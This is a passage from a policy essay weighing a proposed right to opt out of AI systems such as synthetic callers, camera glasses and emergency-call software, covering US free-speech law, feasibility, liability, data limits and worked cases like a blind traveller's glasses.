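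### Whether it would restrict speech

Eugene Volokh, a free speech scholar, has argued that a right to control information about yourself is also a right to stop other people speaking about you. American courts take this kind of argument seriously. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

Letting people refuse contact is on safer legal ground than letting them refuse to be recorded. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them certain advertisements, reasoning that nobody has a right to press material on an unwilling person at home. A federal appeals court upheld the Do Not Call Registry in 2004, partly because each person decides whether to join. An opt-out from AI calls would follow the same pattern, though a rule that treated political calls differently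 from others would be harder to defend in court.

A mandatory opt-out is harder to justify for recording in public. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers at work. Under the proposal, an officer filmed with camera glasses would be a bystander and could refuse, which would let officials block evidence against them. A defensible rule would exempt journalism and recordings of officials on duty. It could still cover what operators do with the recordings afterwards, such as matching faces to names.

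### Whether anyone could build it

Some systems, such as the face recognition cameras, have to process a person's data before they can detect that the person has refused. For driverless cars, honoring a refusal would be dangerous, because a car that stopped detecting pedestrians who object to its cameras could hit them.

These examples defeat the proposal only if refusing means the system must not detect the person at all. The car must detect that somebody is in the road, but it does not need to identify them or keep the footage once it has passed safely. A pedestrian could therefore refuse identification and storage without any risk. The company should treat everyone who passes as if they had refused, since it cannot tell who has.

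The impossibility of an individual opt-out, as with a watchlist, is not an argument for deployment. A legislature may decide to permit a watchlist for violent offenders, but it should justify that decision by the benefits, not by claiming that passers-by agreed.

### Disclosure, liability and limits on data

Other reformers would regulate the operator directly instead of relying on refusals. In *A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that there is "no liberty" in expecting people to manage their privacy app by app. He proposes privacy settings that people choose once for all their apps, a right to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, and clear liability, with a ban on contracts that force disputes into private arbitration.

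The great advantage of liability is that it protects people who never notice the system. The operator also knows its system better than the people it affects, so it can usually prevent harm at lower cost. The UK's consumer protection authority, the CMA, already applies this principle to businesses that use AI. Under its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, a business should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.

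Frazier and the CMA both have customers in mind, but a passer-by has no contract to enforce. Liability also works badly for small losses. EU law lets people claim compensation for distress, with no minimum level of seriousness, but they have to prove they suffered damage, and few will do that over one unwanted recording. Fixed damages like those in American robocall law and the Illinois biometric law would make liability more useful to bystanders.

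Limits on data use would protect more people than any opt-out. If the law required AI note-taker companies to delete guests' voice recordings after transcription and never train on their words, guests would be protected without having to ask. But such limits would not prevent unwanted contact, since an automated caller that keeps no data can still phone someone ten times a day.

The case for making an opt-out compulsory is therefore strongest for systems that seek people out, such as synthetic callers and agents that write to strangers. The operator chooses whom to approach, so it can first check whether they have refused, and it loses only contact that the person did not want. For systems that record whoever is present, limits on storage and identification would usually protect people more than an opt-out, with a one-step refusal added in smaller settings such as meetings. Both kinds of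 system need the fourth condition, because outsiders cannot see whether an operator has kept its word.

### An emergency call

Suppose a man collapses at home and his daughter rings the emergency number. Software listens to the call and warns the human dispatcher if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. The daughter chose to ring but not to deal with AI, and her father is a bystander who cannot speak.

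In a trial published in 2021, researchers tested this kind of warning on emergency calls in Copenhagen. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of confirmed cardiac arrests with the alerts and 90.5 per cent without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On that evidence, a refusal would have done patients little harm, though refusing a better system could do more.

Notice is a bigger problem. A five-second announcement on each of 2,000 calls a day would take nearly three hours of dispatchers' time and delay help for callers who are dealing with an emergency. Letting people refuse the AI also makes little sense, because the daughter should not be able to refuse a useful warning on her father's behalf, and he cannot be asked. Shany notes that people may even claim AI as part of their right to the highest attainable standard of health.

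The opt-out requirement should therefore not apply during the call if a human dispatcher remains in charge. The service could announce the system publicly and publish its error rates, and a health authority could check them. After the emergency, the family should be able to refuse any use of the recording to train a commercial product. The EU's AI Act classes systems that prioritise emergency calls as high-risk, but the duties this places on operators have been postponed until December 2027.

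The answer would be different if a synthetic voice took the calls itself when every dispatcher was busy. The caller should then be able to say "person" and keep their place in the queue. They might still wait 90 seconds longer than someone who accepted the AI. An operator cannot promise equal speed when it has no free staff, so the third condition should guarantee a human but not an equally quick one. The service should also be barred from cutting staff so far that the wait punishes callers for refusing the AI.

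### A blind traveller's glasses

Read literally, the proposal would make camera glasses unusable for a blind traveller trying to find the right platform at a busy station. The glasses would have to announce themselves to everyone in view, and one objector in a crowd of 200 could cut off the traveller's help. Article 50 requires neither, because the assistant converses with the wearer and not with the people it sees.

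Here the condition about essential services protects the wrong person. Passers-by lose very little if a machine's camera briefly captures them, while the traveller may lose the ability to get home alone. British law settles a similar conflict over assistance dogs, which taxi drivers must carry even if they dislike dogs. A driver with a medical reason, such as a severe allergy, can get an exemption.

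The same approach supports the compromise already suggested for smart glasses, under which the glasses would need a signal only when they save or share a picture or identify someone. An independent tester could check that the company kept nothing else by sending known faces past the camera and searching the company's servers for traces of them. Passers-by would have nothing to notice or refuse, and the traveller would not have to explain a disability to each of them.

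A refusal is justified in some places even if the company deletes everything. In a changing room, for example, people could ask the traveller to take the glasses off, and a member of staff could then guide the traveller.
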